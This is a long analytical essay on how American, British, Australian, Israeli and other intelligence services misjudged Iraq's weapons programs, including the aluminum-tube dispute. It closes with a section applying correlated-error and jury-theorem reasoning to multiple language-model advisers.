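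United Nations resolutions barred Iraq from importing aluminum tubing this strong for any military purpose. Iraq had reason to hide the purchase whether the tubes were for centrifuges or ordinary rockets, so its secrecy was poor evidence for either use.

Some CIA officials saw the order as the first tangible proof of an Iraqi centrifuge program. In December 2000 the American agencies had still thought that Iraq had taken no major steps to revive its nuclear program. The *Case Study* treats the discovery of the order as the point when that judgment began to change.

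### What a centrifuge needs and what a rocket needs

A gas centrifuge increases the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. Its main part is the rotor, a thin-walled tube that is closed at both ends and spins uranium gas at very high speed. Each machine enriches only a little uranium, so a bomb program has to connect thousands of them with pipes.

Iraq ordered tubes made of 7075-T6, an aluminum alloy strong enough for a centrifuge rotor, and every American agency agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges from them. But the tubes matched the casing of the Nasser 81, a short-range artillery rocket that Iraq had been making since the 1980s, rather than the rotors in the Zippe centrifuge, an early design the CIA compared them with.

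| | Tubes Iraq ordered | Rotor of a Zippe centrifuge | Nasser 81 rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | About 58 to 100 mm in published designs | 81 mm |
| Length | 900 mm | Under about 400 mm for a rotor 81 mm wide | 900 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | About 0.3 mm at first, later about 1 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Surface | Anodized, a protective coating | Uncoated | Anodizing is standard for rockets |

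To make such a rotor, Iraq would have had to cut each tube to less than half its length and machine away more than two-thirds of the wall. According to the Committee of Privy Counsellors, this meant removing metal from both the inside and the outside. The Committee found this puzzling because Iraq had asked the manufacturer for very fine tolerances, and the machining would have wasted much of that precision.

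Iraq had declared its rocket tubes to the United Nations and the IAEA in 1996, five years before the seizure. The Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), an intelligence note from that September, reported that inspectors found more than 66,000 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions in 1996. The inspectors also reportedly confirmed that the factory was producing rockets. Anyone with these records could see that Iraq might simply be replenishing its stock.

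### Why most American agencies chose the centrifuge

The CIA's case depended heavily on an analyst whom the press called "Joe", a former engineer in the American centrifuge program. Albright reports that Joe presented his analysis to IAEA experts in Vienna in July 2001. Energy Department experts had already pointed out that his calculation of the rotor's weight omitted the end caps and an internal baffle. He added the missing parts but kept the total weight down by assuming that Iraq would thin the walls from 3.3 mm to 1 mm. Some of the IAEA experts had built aluminum Zippe centrifuges themselves, and they told him why they thought he was wrong. Two senior IAEA officials later told Albright they had learned, second-hand, that Joe went home and reported that the IAEA supported him.

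The CIA had a better argument, based on Iraq's circumstances. German engineers had helped Iraq build an advanced centrifuge with a carbon-fiber rotor before the Gulf War. The CIA reasoned that without such help Iraq would build what it could, and that the only centrifuges it had built mostly on its own were old designs with thick aluminum rotors. In the 1980s Iraq had worked on one of these, the Beams centrifuge, whose walls were more than 3 mm thick. If Iraq planned to return to that design, the thickness of the new tubes was a weaker objection to the CIA's view.

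The Energy Department replied that nobody had enriched uranium with a Beams centrifuge in anything larger than a pilot plant. Iraq had dropped the design in 1989 without putting uranium gas into its machines. A centrifuge made from the new tubes would have had only a fourth or a fifth of the capacity of Iraq's carbon-fiber prototype. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, along with matching numbers of bearings, casings and other parts. According to Albright, nobody detected Iraq buying those parts in such quantities, although its purchases of tubes had been fairly easy to detect.

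The majority's other arguments were weaker. The agencies wrote in the October 2002 estimate that Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 a tube showed how important the purchase was, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes without the tight tolerances. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency also thought the tolerances were too strict for rockets. The Energy Department agreed that they seemed excessive, but pointed out that Iraq had used tighter ones for its earlier centrifuges and that inexperienced engineers often specify too much precision when they copy equipment.

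The CIA appeared to have an independent second opinion on whether the tubes were for rockets. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists on conventional weapons, judged in September 2002 that Iraq was "highly unlikely" to want such tubes for rocket motors. This made the CIA's analysts more confident. But the Center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. They thought the tubes' walls were too thick for a rocket, although Iraq's rockets had walls of exactly that thickness. The Energy Department had published the dimensions in August 2001, but the analysts said they had never received its paper. The Center later conceded that light rockets of this type typically use the same alloy.

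The specialists' opinion was therefore a second judgment made without the most important fact. The CIA could have tested that opinion by getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied the Nasser 81. One of its officers suggested this, but the CIA rejected the idea in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

More testing did not settle the argument, and a former senior intelligence official told the Robb-Silberman commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline". A CIA contractor spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the agencies cited this in the estimate as a rough sign that the tubes could work as rotors. In January 2003 further tests seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had mistaken failures of the test equipment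 for failures of the tubes. The contractors then issued a correction, which the CIA took as proof that the tubes could spin at 90,000 revolutions per minute, but the Energy Department was not persuaded.

### The rocket explanation as a "cover story"

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. The Army's specialists called this "a poorly disguised cover story" and reasoned that Iraq was using it because Iraq knew its nuclear plans had been "compromised". The CIA also told senior officials that Iraq had set up a cover story, and suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports about the agencies' disagreement.

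The suspicion was understandable, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before 1991 and its middlemen lied about this purchase too. When the Australian supplier asked about the tubes' final use, the Jordanian company's owner said a Canadian firm would machine them into flanges and pulleys for cars. A letter from the firm supported him, but Albright later telephoned the man who had signed it and found that he was the owner of the Jordanian company.

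Iraq would probably have said the tubes were for rockets whether or not it was true. The analysts could fairly have ignored this explanation, but they were wrong to treat it as evidence for the nuclear theory.

They also had better evidence about the rockets than Iraq's word, because inspectors had seen thousands of the older tubes during the 1990s, long before the United States intercepted anything. If the rocket program was a cover for the new order, Iraq must have begun the deception years before it needed to and built large numbers of real rockets to support it. The *Case Study* concluded that some analysts had made the nuclear theory impossible to disprove by counting both confirming and contradictory facts in its favor.

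### Dissent that left the headline unchanged

When the agencies met to agree on the October 2002 estimate, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyzes satellite pictures sided with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on the tubes. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Albright criticizes the procedure, in which about ten agencies had one vote each and few had expertise in centrifuges. He thinks Tenet should have referred the question to the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a standing group of technical specialists, which did not evaluate the tubes.

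Counting the agencies on each side exaggerated the independent support for both views, because agencies without centrifuge engineers had to rely largely on someone else's technical judgment. The State Department's bureau, for example, accepted the Energy Department experts' finding that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The IAEA's experts added more to the case that the tubes were for rockets, because they had their own experience building centrifuges and their own records of Iraq's rocket program.

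The two agencies that dissented on the tubes disagreed with each other about whether Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. The State Department's bureau saw at most a limited effort to do so. The Energy Department agreed with the majority that Iraq was reviving the program, citing the reports of uranium from Africa, Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, and activity at suspect sites. The estimate therefore recorded the department with the most centrifuge expertise as dissenting on the tubes, the main piece of evidence, but supporting the conclusion that most agencies drew from them.

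The commission called the Energy Department's position flawed because the other evidence was thin. Nothing showed that Iraq had obtained the magnets or machines, and the department admitted it had no evidence that the magnets were for nuclear work. A former senior intelligence officer said the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively". The department's analyst denied that anyone had pressured the department but told the commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

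The estimate's opening paragraph gave the majority's forecast that Iraq would have a bomb within the decade, and a parenthetical note referred readers to the State Department's view at the end of the key judgments. That view also appeared in the president's summary, so his staff could have known that the agencies disagreed. But the agencies had no rule that a dissent from their best-qualified technical experts should make the main judgment less firm. They expressed only "moderate confidence" that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program, yet described the tubes as "compelling evidence" of it.

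The dissent had even less effect on what officials told the public. On September 8, 2002, Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, said on CNN that the tubes were "really only suited for nuclear weapons programs". Her staff had heard almost a year earlier that the government's leading nuclear experts doubted this, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a 2004 New York Times investigation. Tenet told the newspaper that the agencies had shared the alternative views with the administration.

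### British caution and the point the dossier left out

By the summer of 2001, British intelligence reports had mentioned rocket casings as a possible use for the tubes. One of the earliest said that Iraq had sought tubes of exactly the same specification from Switzerland, "probably for the Iraqi Air Force". British officials consulted the Defence Intelligence Staff and a nuclear expert who had worked for British Nuclear Fuels, but neither could establish what the tubes were for.

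In May 2001 the JIC reported that Iraq was trying to buy aluminum pipes similar to those used in first-generation centrifuges. In March 2002 it wrote that the IAEA accepted that the aluminum would be suitable for centrifuges "with some modifications", and added that there was "no definitive intelligence" that Iraq wanted it for a nuclear program. The Committee of Privy Counsellors praised this caution. But a minister could have read "some modifications" without realizing that Iraq would have to remove most of the metal.

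The Government's September 2002 dossier did not mention that the tubes would need substantial re-engineering before they could be used in centrifuges. It stated that Iraq had repeatedly tried to acquire 60,000 or more "specialised aluminium tubes", and that such aluminum was subject to export controls because of its possible use in centrifuges. It kept the JIC's statement that there was no definitive intelligence of a nuclear purpose, so readers could see that the Government was uncertain, but they did not have the main technical reason. The Committee concluded that this omission had "materially" strengthened the impression that the tubes were suitable for centrifuges.

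The British and American assessments show that governments can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The JIC and the Energy Department gave weight to the engineering problems and the rocket explanation, while the majority in Washington mostly dismissed both. But doubts about the tubes, the best-known piece of evidence, did not lead either the JIC or the Energy Department to abandon the broader belief that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear weapons program. The JIC judged in March 2002 that it was, and the Government wrote in the dossier that Iraq was "almost certainly" seeking its own ability to enrich uranium.

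### What the IAEA and the Iraq Survey Group found

After inspections resumed in late 2002, the IAEA examined the rocket program's sites and documents. It learned that Iraq had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a small number of imported rockets. On March 7, 2003, it reported that Iraq's efforts to buy the tubes were not likely to be related to centrifuges, and that it was "highly unlikely" Iraq could have redesigned them for that use. The Army's specialists and the CIA had continued to hold the opposite view after the estimate appeared.

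After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group reached the same conclusion as the IAEA. It found no drawings for a centrifuge with an 81-mm rotor and no sign that Iraq had bought or made the other parts. Jafar Diya Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment program before 1991, told the Group that making rotors from the tubes was possible but impractical. He also said that rockets would have been a poor cover story, because Iraq had trouble importing anything. Iraq also had 500 tons of 120-mm aluminum shafts from before the Gulf War. A wider tube would have been better for a centrifuge, but Iraq was using these shafts in its rocket program.

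Some facts did not fit the rocket explanation neatly. Rocket experts told the Committee of Privy Counsellors that steel would have been a better material and that the tolerances were far finer than a rocket required. The Survey Group found that Iraq had previously used less precise tubes in its rockets and that, in the last months before the war, Iraq accepted lower-quality tubes made in Iraq while still seeking better ones abroad.

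The Survey Group attributed the tubes' tight specifications largely to fear and bad management. The rockets were inaccurate, and the head of Iraq's arms industry demanded quick results. His engineers had no time to study the cause, so they tightened the specifications, hoping this would help. Some did so to appear effective. From outside Iraq, the tighter specifications could look like the precision of a nuclear program. By March 2005 the CIA's analysts agreed that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but the agency had still not published a reassessment.

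## Other governments' assessments and other explanations of the error

The Australian case is the closest thing to a test of how shared sources affected judgments about Iraq. Australia's analysts got nearly all their intelligence on Iraqi weapons from allies, yet they were more cautious than the Americans and the British, and the country's two assessment agencies came to disagree. Israel, the Netherlands and France were also suspicious of Iraq. Some explanations for so much agreement among governments don't depend on shared reports.

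### Two Australian readings of allied reports

In Australia, the Office of National Assessments (ONA) reports to the prime minister, and the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO) mainly serves the armed forces. About 97% of the intelligence on Iraq came from partner agencies abroad, according to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on ASIO, ASIS and DSD's *Intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2003). There were ten times as many reports from September 2002 until the invasion as in the previous eight months. Only 22% came from "tested" sources, which had a record of reliable reporting, and the committee could not tell how many sources the reports came from.

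Australian analysts were badly placed to check foreign reports and generally accepted the reliability ratings that came with them. Flood (2004), in *Report of the Inquiry into Australian Intelligence Agencies*, a review for the prime minister, found that descriptions of sources tended to use a small set of standard phrases. He added that foreign material is harder to challenge when analysts have little else to compare it with.

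DIO stayed cautious anyway. On December 31, 2002, it wrote that it knew of no current production of chemical weapons in Iraq and no production of biological weapons since 1991. On March 10, 2003, it said that confirming the mobile plants would require finding trailers or rail cars with production equipment inside, along with evidence that germ agents had been used. Nobody had found either. This was a much stricter test than asking whether Curveball's design was technically plausible.

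ONA became more certain. On January 31, 2003, it wrote that the intelligence "paints a circumstantial picture that is conclusive overall", though no single item was irrefutable. It cited a report that Iraq had ordered an artillery unit to make sure inspectors found no chemical residues on its equipment, and concluded that Saddam "must have WMD". A week later it wrote that Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council "provides confirmation" of this. But ONA and DIO said they saw virtually all the American reporting on Iraq, so a speech based on that reporting could confirm very little.

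The two agencies had the same reports, but DIO had more weapons expertise. Flood counted six to ten weapons analysts working on Iraq at DIO, all with relevant technical qualifications or experience, including several who had worked with United Nations inspectors. ONA had one or two, with no specific technical background. DIO also knew of tension among the American agencies and tried to allow for bias in what they sent. Its officials told the Parliamentary Joint Committee that DIO and ONA differed over whether to "infer the worst" from incomplete evidence.

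Both agencies were still wrong. DIO thought that Iraq probably still had a limited stockpile of old chemical weapons and had kept some old germ agents. Its caution about allied reports did stop it from claiming that Iraq was making new weapons.

### Israeli assessments that could return from abroad

Just before the war, Israeli intelligence judged it nearly certain that Iraq had some chemical and biological weapons and scores of missiles that could reach Israel. The government told the public to prepare sealed rooms and keep protective kits within reach. *The Committee of Enquiry into the Intelligence System* (2004), a report by the Knesset Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee, traced how the estimate rose from several missiles to tens and, in the last weeks before the fighting, to between 50 and 100. Yuval Steinitz, who led the inquiry, said there was "no explanation" for the increase since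 1998, according to the Arms Control Association.

As in Australia, some Israeli agencies were more careful than others. The Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and Air Force Intelligence expressed clear doubts in the assessments they gave the inquiry, whereas before the war Military Intelligence had presented Iraq's capabilities as facts. Several people in the security services had doubted that Iraq had 50 to 100 missiles, but nobody told the government there was a realistic possibility that it did not.

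The Israeli assessment relied considerably on those of foreign services, especially American ones. The inquiry thought the international consensus had developed partly through a "vicious circle". Israel could share an assessment with an ally, which would use it in forming its own judgment, and Israel could then take that judgment as support from a second reliable service. Such circular reporting of conclusions would be harder to detect than the circulation of a raw report, because each service rewrites a conclusion in its own words and mixes it with other evidence.

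The committee thought it "not impossible" for an assessment to leave Israel and come back, but it did not trace one that had. It also recorded a conjecture that intelligence services tend to share their leaders' conclusions and say less about doubts and rejected arguments. If so, an ally could receive the Mossad's conclusion without the doubts that went with it.

The inquiry nevertheless treated foreign agreement as evidence when it judged the Israeli analysts. A majority of its members found the analysts' error reasonable, partly because foreign assessments were similar and sometimes more alarming. The committee called those assessments a "natural anchor" and mentioned the 45-minute claim, which depended on a report that SIS withdrew six months later. One member, Haim Ramon, dissented and argued that Israeli intelligence should have dared to say that Iraq posed no real danger to Israel.

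The Forward's *Senate Report on Iraq Intel Points to Role of Jerusalem* quotes the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 conclusion that American agencies "depended too heavily on defectors and foreign government services". Israel was relying on American assessments while the Americans were relying on foreign services for information they could not collect themselves, so each could overestimate how much the other knew.

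### The Netherlands and France

In the Netherlands, a committee led by Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Supreme Court, found in 2010 that the two Dutch intelligence services had little information of their own on Iraq's weapons and depended heavily on foreign services. It also found that their assessments were more reserved than ministers' statements in parliament. As in Australia, analysts could depend on allied reports without repeating everything their allies claimed.

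France voted in November 2002 for Security Council Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in breach of its obligations to disarm. French leaders opposed the invasion but continued to call on Iraq to disarm. Flood cites such statements as a sign that the concern was widespread. He adds that before the invasion, only Iraq's government claimed that Iraq had no banned weapons and was not working on them.

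The French position is weak evidence of what French intelligence believed. A government can demand disarmament because it thinks weapons may exist, and many governments said publicly that their existence remained unproven. France also did not have entirely separate evidence, since it had based its first assessment of the Niger story on the forged papers. But its position shows that a government could take the suspicion seriously without wanting a war.

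### What the services learned from 1991

In November 1990 the American agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. The *Case Study* calls this discovery humbling and says it had a major influence on later assessments. Iraq also hid its biological weapons program from inspectors until 1995.

Other services had also been surprised. Flood writes that the Australian intelligence community remembered having underestimated Iraq. These services had all learned that Iraq could hide a large program from them, so analysts in several countries could come to distrust a lack of evidence even without exchanging reports.

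The lesson of 1991 can explain the suspicion of Iraq, but not why the American claims became so much stronger shortly before the war. In October 1997, the American agencies' nuclear specialists still wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. They estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, and were unsure whether that period had begun. The firmer judgments came after Curveball's reports and the discovery that Iraq had ordered aluminum tubes. The memory of 1991 made analysts more willing to accept this new evidence and to explain away what contradicted it.

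### Iraq's missing records and Saddam's behavior

When United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998, more than 20,000 chemical munitions, 1.5 metric tons of chemical agent and nearly two tons of material for growing germs remained unaccounted for. These figures were also a shared source. Australian analysts relied on them, and the JIC later used the unaccounted-for weapons to defend its judgments. Governments knew they were all using the inspectors' figures, so they had no reason to mistake the figures for separate confirmation.

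Governments could still misread the figures, which Flood points out were gaps in the accounts, not a known stockpile. Some of the starting totals came from Iraq, and nobody could verify them independently. If Iraq had overstated what it once had or kept poor records of what it destroyed, the missing weapons might never have existed or might already be gone. In March 1999 a panel of senior experts appointed by the Security Council judged that "the bulk" of Iraq's banned weapons had been eliminated.

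Saddam obstructed the inspectors even when he faced an invasion, which made the innocent explanation seem less likely. Analysts reasoned that a ruler with nothing to hide would cooperate to save himself. Flood considers this a reasonable assumption and blames much of the error on Saddam's disastrous miscalculation.

The Parliamentary Joint Committee thought analysts should have considered other reasons for Saddam's behavior. He might have wanted to deter Iran, a motive he later described to his interrogators. His officials might not have had the records that inspectors demanded, might have resented intrusive searches, or might have been afraid to tell the truth in a dictatorship. The committee argued that sanctions, bombing and inspections could have worked, and that analysts had all the elements of this argument before the war.

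Better access to the Iraqi government might not have settled the matter. According to the *Case Study*, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy chemical and biological stocks. The American press reported in 2006 that the CIA had received information before the war from Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, through a third party sponsored by France. He reportedly said that Iraq had no active nuclear or biological weapons program but did have poison gas. Some American senators later disputed this and wrote that the documents showed him saying Iraq did have weapons programs. On either account, a senior official with no connection to Curveball was at least partly wrong about Iraq's weapons.

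### The dispute over political pressure

President Bush's administration wanted strong intelligence on Iraq, and critics suspect that analysts supplied it for that reason. The Robb-Silberman commission found no evidence of this. Its *Case Study* reported that analysts "universally asserted" that political pressure had not caused them to change their judgments, and blamed scarce intelligence and poor analysis for the error.

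In *You Can't Handle the Truth*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, Cirincione (2005) argues that the commission's own evidence contradicts this finding. He points to two WINPAC analysts who went to Iraq after the invasion. One reported serious doubts about Curveball, and the other pressed for a reassessment of the claims about chemical weapons. Both had to leave WINPAC. The director of the first analyst's office accused him of "making waves". Cirincione links this to CIA managers' worry about how a reversal would look to policymakers.

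This is good evidence that political considerations delayed the correction, but it doesn't show that they caused the original mistake, because the two analysts raised their doubts months after the invasion. Cirincione also cites prewar press interviews in which intelligence officers said they were being pushed to support the administration's claims, and a lawsuit by a CIA officer who said his superiors had told him to falsify reports. Cirincione concedes that these allegations may be wrong but objects that the commission did not discuss them.

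He also asks why the agencies' poor methods had not produced equally alarming estimates between 1998 and 2001. New evidence is part of the answer, since Curveball's reports and the news of the tubes arrived during those years. But the agencies adopted some of their firmest wording in the autumn of 2002, a year after the main stream of Curveball's reports had ended. Political demand, the hurried preparation of an estimate and the repetition of old claims could all have contributed to that wording.

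Paul Pillar, then the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East, later argued that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and that analysts knew which conclusions it would welcome. An analyst in that atmosphere could truthfully say that nobody had ordered him to change anything, so the commission's interviews were better suited to detecting direct orders than the subtler pressure Pillar described. Cirincione adds that the commission apparently questioned no senior officials outside the intelligence agencies.

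In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee also found no proof that officials had pressured analysts. In a 2008 report, it mainly compared officials' public statements with the intelligence available to them. It found that the intelligence supported many of the statements about Iraqi weapons, but that these statements often left out doubts and disagreements. This is evidence that officials exaggerated, but not that they caused the analysts' error.

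Australia had a similar dispute. On September 12, 2002, ONA wrote that there was "no firm evidence" of new production of chemical or biological weapons. The next day, in an unclassified compilation meant for ministers' speeches, it wrote that Iraq was "highly likely" to have such weapons. Both claims could be true, because Iraq could have kept old weapons without making new ones. But the Parliamentary Joint Committee found the change hard to explain and thought ONA might have responded, at least unconsciously, to "policy running strong".

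Flood disagreed, finding that only one intelligence judgment in the compilation differed from earlier reporting, and only in degree, and that the foreign ministry's comments on the draft had not affected the judgments. He dated the significant split between ONA and DIO to late January 2003. Flood examined large volumes of raw and finished intelligence, while the parliamentary inquiry received only 26 ONA assessments and 14 of DIO's 189, according to Anthony Albanese, then an opposition member of parliament. Flood's dating is therefore more reliable, though it doesn't rule out unconscious influence.

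Political pressure probably affected how officials presented the evidence and how long they defended it more than it affected the initial suspicion that Iraq had weapons. Pressure cannot explain why DIO stayed cautious even though its government joined the invasion, or why German intelligence told the Bundestag about mobile laboratories while the German government opposed the war.

### Whether better procedure would have changed the conclusion

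The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied intelligence failures, argued that better analysis would have made the American agencies less confident but would not have changed their conclusion. He thought that, given Iraq's history and behavior, the most plausible reading was still that it had banned weapons. Flood similarly doubted that better procedure would have changed Australia's basic judgment. He thought it would at best have produced more qualified assessments and some less likely alternatives for ministers to consider.

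DIO's record supports Jervis's argument about the old weapons, because its analysts were more careful than most and still believed Iraq had them. His argument is weaker on the claim that Iraq was making new ones, because DIO disagreed with the British and American agencies and found no evidence of production. A government deciding whether to go to war would also have had good reason to distinguish a country that might have kept some old shells from one that was making biological agents on trucks.

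Jervis's conclusion also depends on what evidence the better procedure would have included. From November 2002, analysts could have compared their beliefs with the results of new inspections in Iraq.

### What the inspectors could have corrected

The inspectors were the best independent source before the war. They could visit sites, open containers and compare what they saw with Iraqi records. In four months they made 731 unannounced inspections at 411 sites. On February 14, 2003, Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, reported that his teams had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. On March 7 he reported that they had looked for mobile plants and found mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity. The IAEA reported the same day that after months of intrusive inspections it had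 found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program.

The inspectors did not clear Iraq. In January, Blix's organization reported that Iraq was stalling interviews with scientists and had not answered important questions about its past programs. The Israeli inquiry counted an inspectors' report from March among the reasons for suspecting Iraq. But Blix had warned that unaccounted-for weapons did not necessarily exist. On March 11, ONA nevertheless wrote that Iraq claimed to have no banned weapons and that American and United Nations inspectors' assessments "say the opposite".

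The more likely the inspectors were to find any weapons Iraq had, the more a fruitless search should have lowered an analyst's confidence that it had them. Suppose an analyst was 85% sure that Iraq had weapons. If the inspectors had a 30% chance of finding them, a fruitless search would lower his confidence to about 80%. If they had a 70% chance, it would fall to about 63%. In January ONA had written that inspectors could not find all of Iraq's weapons "even if given years". An analyst who took this to mean that they would probably find nothing, even if Iraq had weapons, would have had little reason to change his mind when they found none.

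Inspectors had a better chance of checking some claims than others. A few shells would have been easy to hide, but inspectors could test a description of a particular building. They did this in February at Djerf al Nadaf, where the wall and the missing garage doors contradicted Curveball's account. To investigate the tubes, they could also examine rocket factories and records. These results were more informative than a general failure to find weapons because they bore directly on the main evidence.

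Lord Butler and his fellow Privy Counsellors were surprised that British officials had not re-evaluated the quality of their intelligence in early 2003, as more and more inspections found nothing. The officials had another reason to do so by mid-February, when SIS knew that one of its own sources on chemical and biological weapons had been lying to it.

### How much of each error the explanations account for

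Shared sources explain more of the error about biological weapons than about other weapons. The American agencies suspected that Iraq was reviving its biological program before Curveball, and they would probably have kept suspecting it without him. His reports supplied most of the evidence that Iraq was producing biological agents on trucks, and they affected both the American and the British assessments. The lesson of 1991 made his story easier to believe. Without his reports, a careful analyst might have reached DIO's view that Iraq probably had some biological agents left but that there was no evidence of new production.

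The nuclear error came more from reasoning, since the JIC and most American agencies drew different conclusions from the same tubes. The fear of being fooled again helps explain why the American majority dismissed the view that the tubes were for rockets. The forged Niger papers added some support to the nuclear case. The nuclear error was probably the easiest to correct before the war, because the IAEA had investigated the tubes and exposed the forgeries by March 7.

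Governments would probably have been wrong about chemical weapons even if they had not shared secret reports. Britain's claims of new production depended largely on its own unreliable informants, and the American agencies admitted that they knew little about the stockpile. The gaps in Iraq's accounts, its earlier use of chemical weapons and Saddam's obstruction led even cautious analysts to think that Iraq still had chemical weapons. Checking whether two allied reports came from the same informant would have done little to correct that belief. Analysts would have had to ask how reliable the old totals were, and why Saddam might act as though he had weapons even if he had none.

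## How often language models make the same mistakes

The Iraq record shows how allied governments once came to be wrong together, but not how often this would happen, because nobody can rerun 2002 with different sources. Shared errors are easier to count in language models, because researchers can put thousands of questions with known answers to several models and compare their mistakes. The results depend on whether the advisers are copies of one model with the same prompt (the text a user gives the model), copies of one model with different inputs, or different models.

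### The effective number of independent advisers

Advisers have correlated errors if they get the same questions wrong more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. To measure this, researchers score each adviser's answers, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right, and calculate the correlation between two advisers' scores. This correlation, called ρ (rho), is 0 if one adviser's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions.

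Suppose two advisers are each wrong on 30% of questions. If their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both are wrong on 9% of questions. If ρ is 0.679, both are wrong on about 23%, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

The effective number of independent advisers is the number of fully independent advisers whose combined opinion would be worth as much as that of a correlated group. For N advisers it is:

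N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from averaging estimates. Averaging N independent estimates divides the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by N. If the errors have correlation ρ, they cancel less well, and the variance of the average is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent advisers. Dividing N by that factor gives the number of independent advisers whose average would have the same variance.

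*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this survey-sampling formula to language models that bet against one another. The paper notes that the formula assumes every pair of advisers is equally correlated. If some pairs are more correlated than others, an average ρ can hide which advisers are redundant. Suppose two of three advisers are exact copies and the third is independent of both. The average ρ is one-third, and the formula gives the equivalent of 1.8 independent advisers. Someone who knew which two were copies could count them once and get the full value of two.

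In their tests, copies of the same model had an average ρ of 0.679. At that value, three advisers count as about 1.27 independent advisers, ten count as about 1.4, and no number of copies could count as more than about 1.47. Applying this figure to three governments that consult one model is only an illustration, because it comes from small models answering questions about common misconceptions, and governments also have their own analysts and evidence.

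### What more jurors can add

The usual argument for consulting more advisers is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that if fourteen independent advisers are each correct 70% of the time, their majority would be correct about 94% of the time.

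But jurors usually all see the same body of evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as jurors are added, the majority's accuracy approaches, but cannot exceed, the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Even an arbitrarily large jury may therefore be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

In an invented example, the shared evidence points the right way 80% of the time, and each juror independently follows it 90% of the time. A single juror is then right 74% of the time and a majority of three about 78%, but the majority of even a very large jury is right no more than 80% of the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports a similar limit when voters rely on a few imperfect sources instead of one.

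Dietrich and List's jurors share the same evidence but interpret it separately. Governments that gave one model the same evidence would share the interpretation too. If every juror in the example copied one reader's verdict, accuracy would stay at 74% however many jurors there were. The theorem does not directly cover governments that give the model separate evidence. Their risk of making the same mistake would depend largely on how often the model misread different reports in the same way.

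### One model with the same prompt

Copies of one model can give different answers because a model chooses its words partly at random. Begin and colleagues measured how far this randomness makes the copies' errors independent. They ran four models repeatedly, without letting the copies see one another's answers. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training; the leading models are much larger. Each question came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and offered one right and one wrong answer. The correlation between runs of the same model averaged 0.679, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral.

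They also had ten copies of Llama trade in a simulated prediction market, where the price of an answer rises as traders bet on it. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone. Varying the number of copies from 5 to 40 made no clear difference. The traders saw the current price before betting, which could have encouraged them to agree, but this cannot explain the similar correlations between the separate runs.

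Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, helped only up to a point. When the researchers raised Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, ρ fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy dropped by only about two percentage points. At 1.5, ρ fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%. The copies' mistakes were more independent at that setting partly because there were more of them.

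An experiment with estimates helps explain why extra copies of a model add so little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers fifteen small models that made Fermi estimates, rough calculations of quantities that are hard to look up. Each model had a typical error on each question, and its individual answers scattered around that error. Once the researchers subtracted the model's average error on a question within a run, the remaining errors had almost no correlation, between −0.01 and 0.03. Averaging many answers from one model therefore removes the scatter but leaves the typical error. A ministry that asks one model twenty times learns more about what that model tends to answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

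Copies of one model can also be wrong together when they judge what someone else is thinking. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model observed a teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Over 250 games, all three were wrong at once far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. For example, three independent observers who were each wrong 20% of the time would all be wrong at once in fewer than one case in a hundred.

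### One model with different inputs

Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation somewhat by assigning ten copies of Llama distinct roles, such as a skeptic, a domain expert and a forecaster who applies Bayes' rule. ρ fell from 0.60 to 0.44 and the effective number rose from about 1.6 to 2, so the ten copies still counted as only about two advisers. Accuracy was 73% with the roles and 70% without them, a difference within the margin of error.

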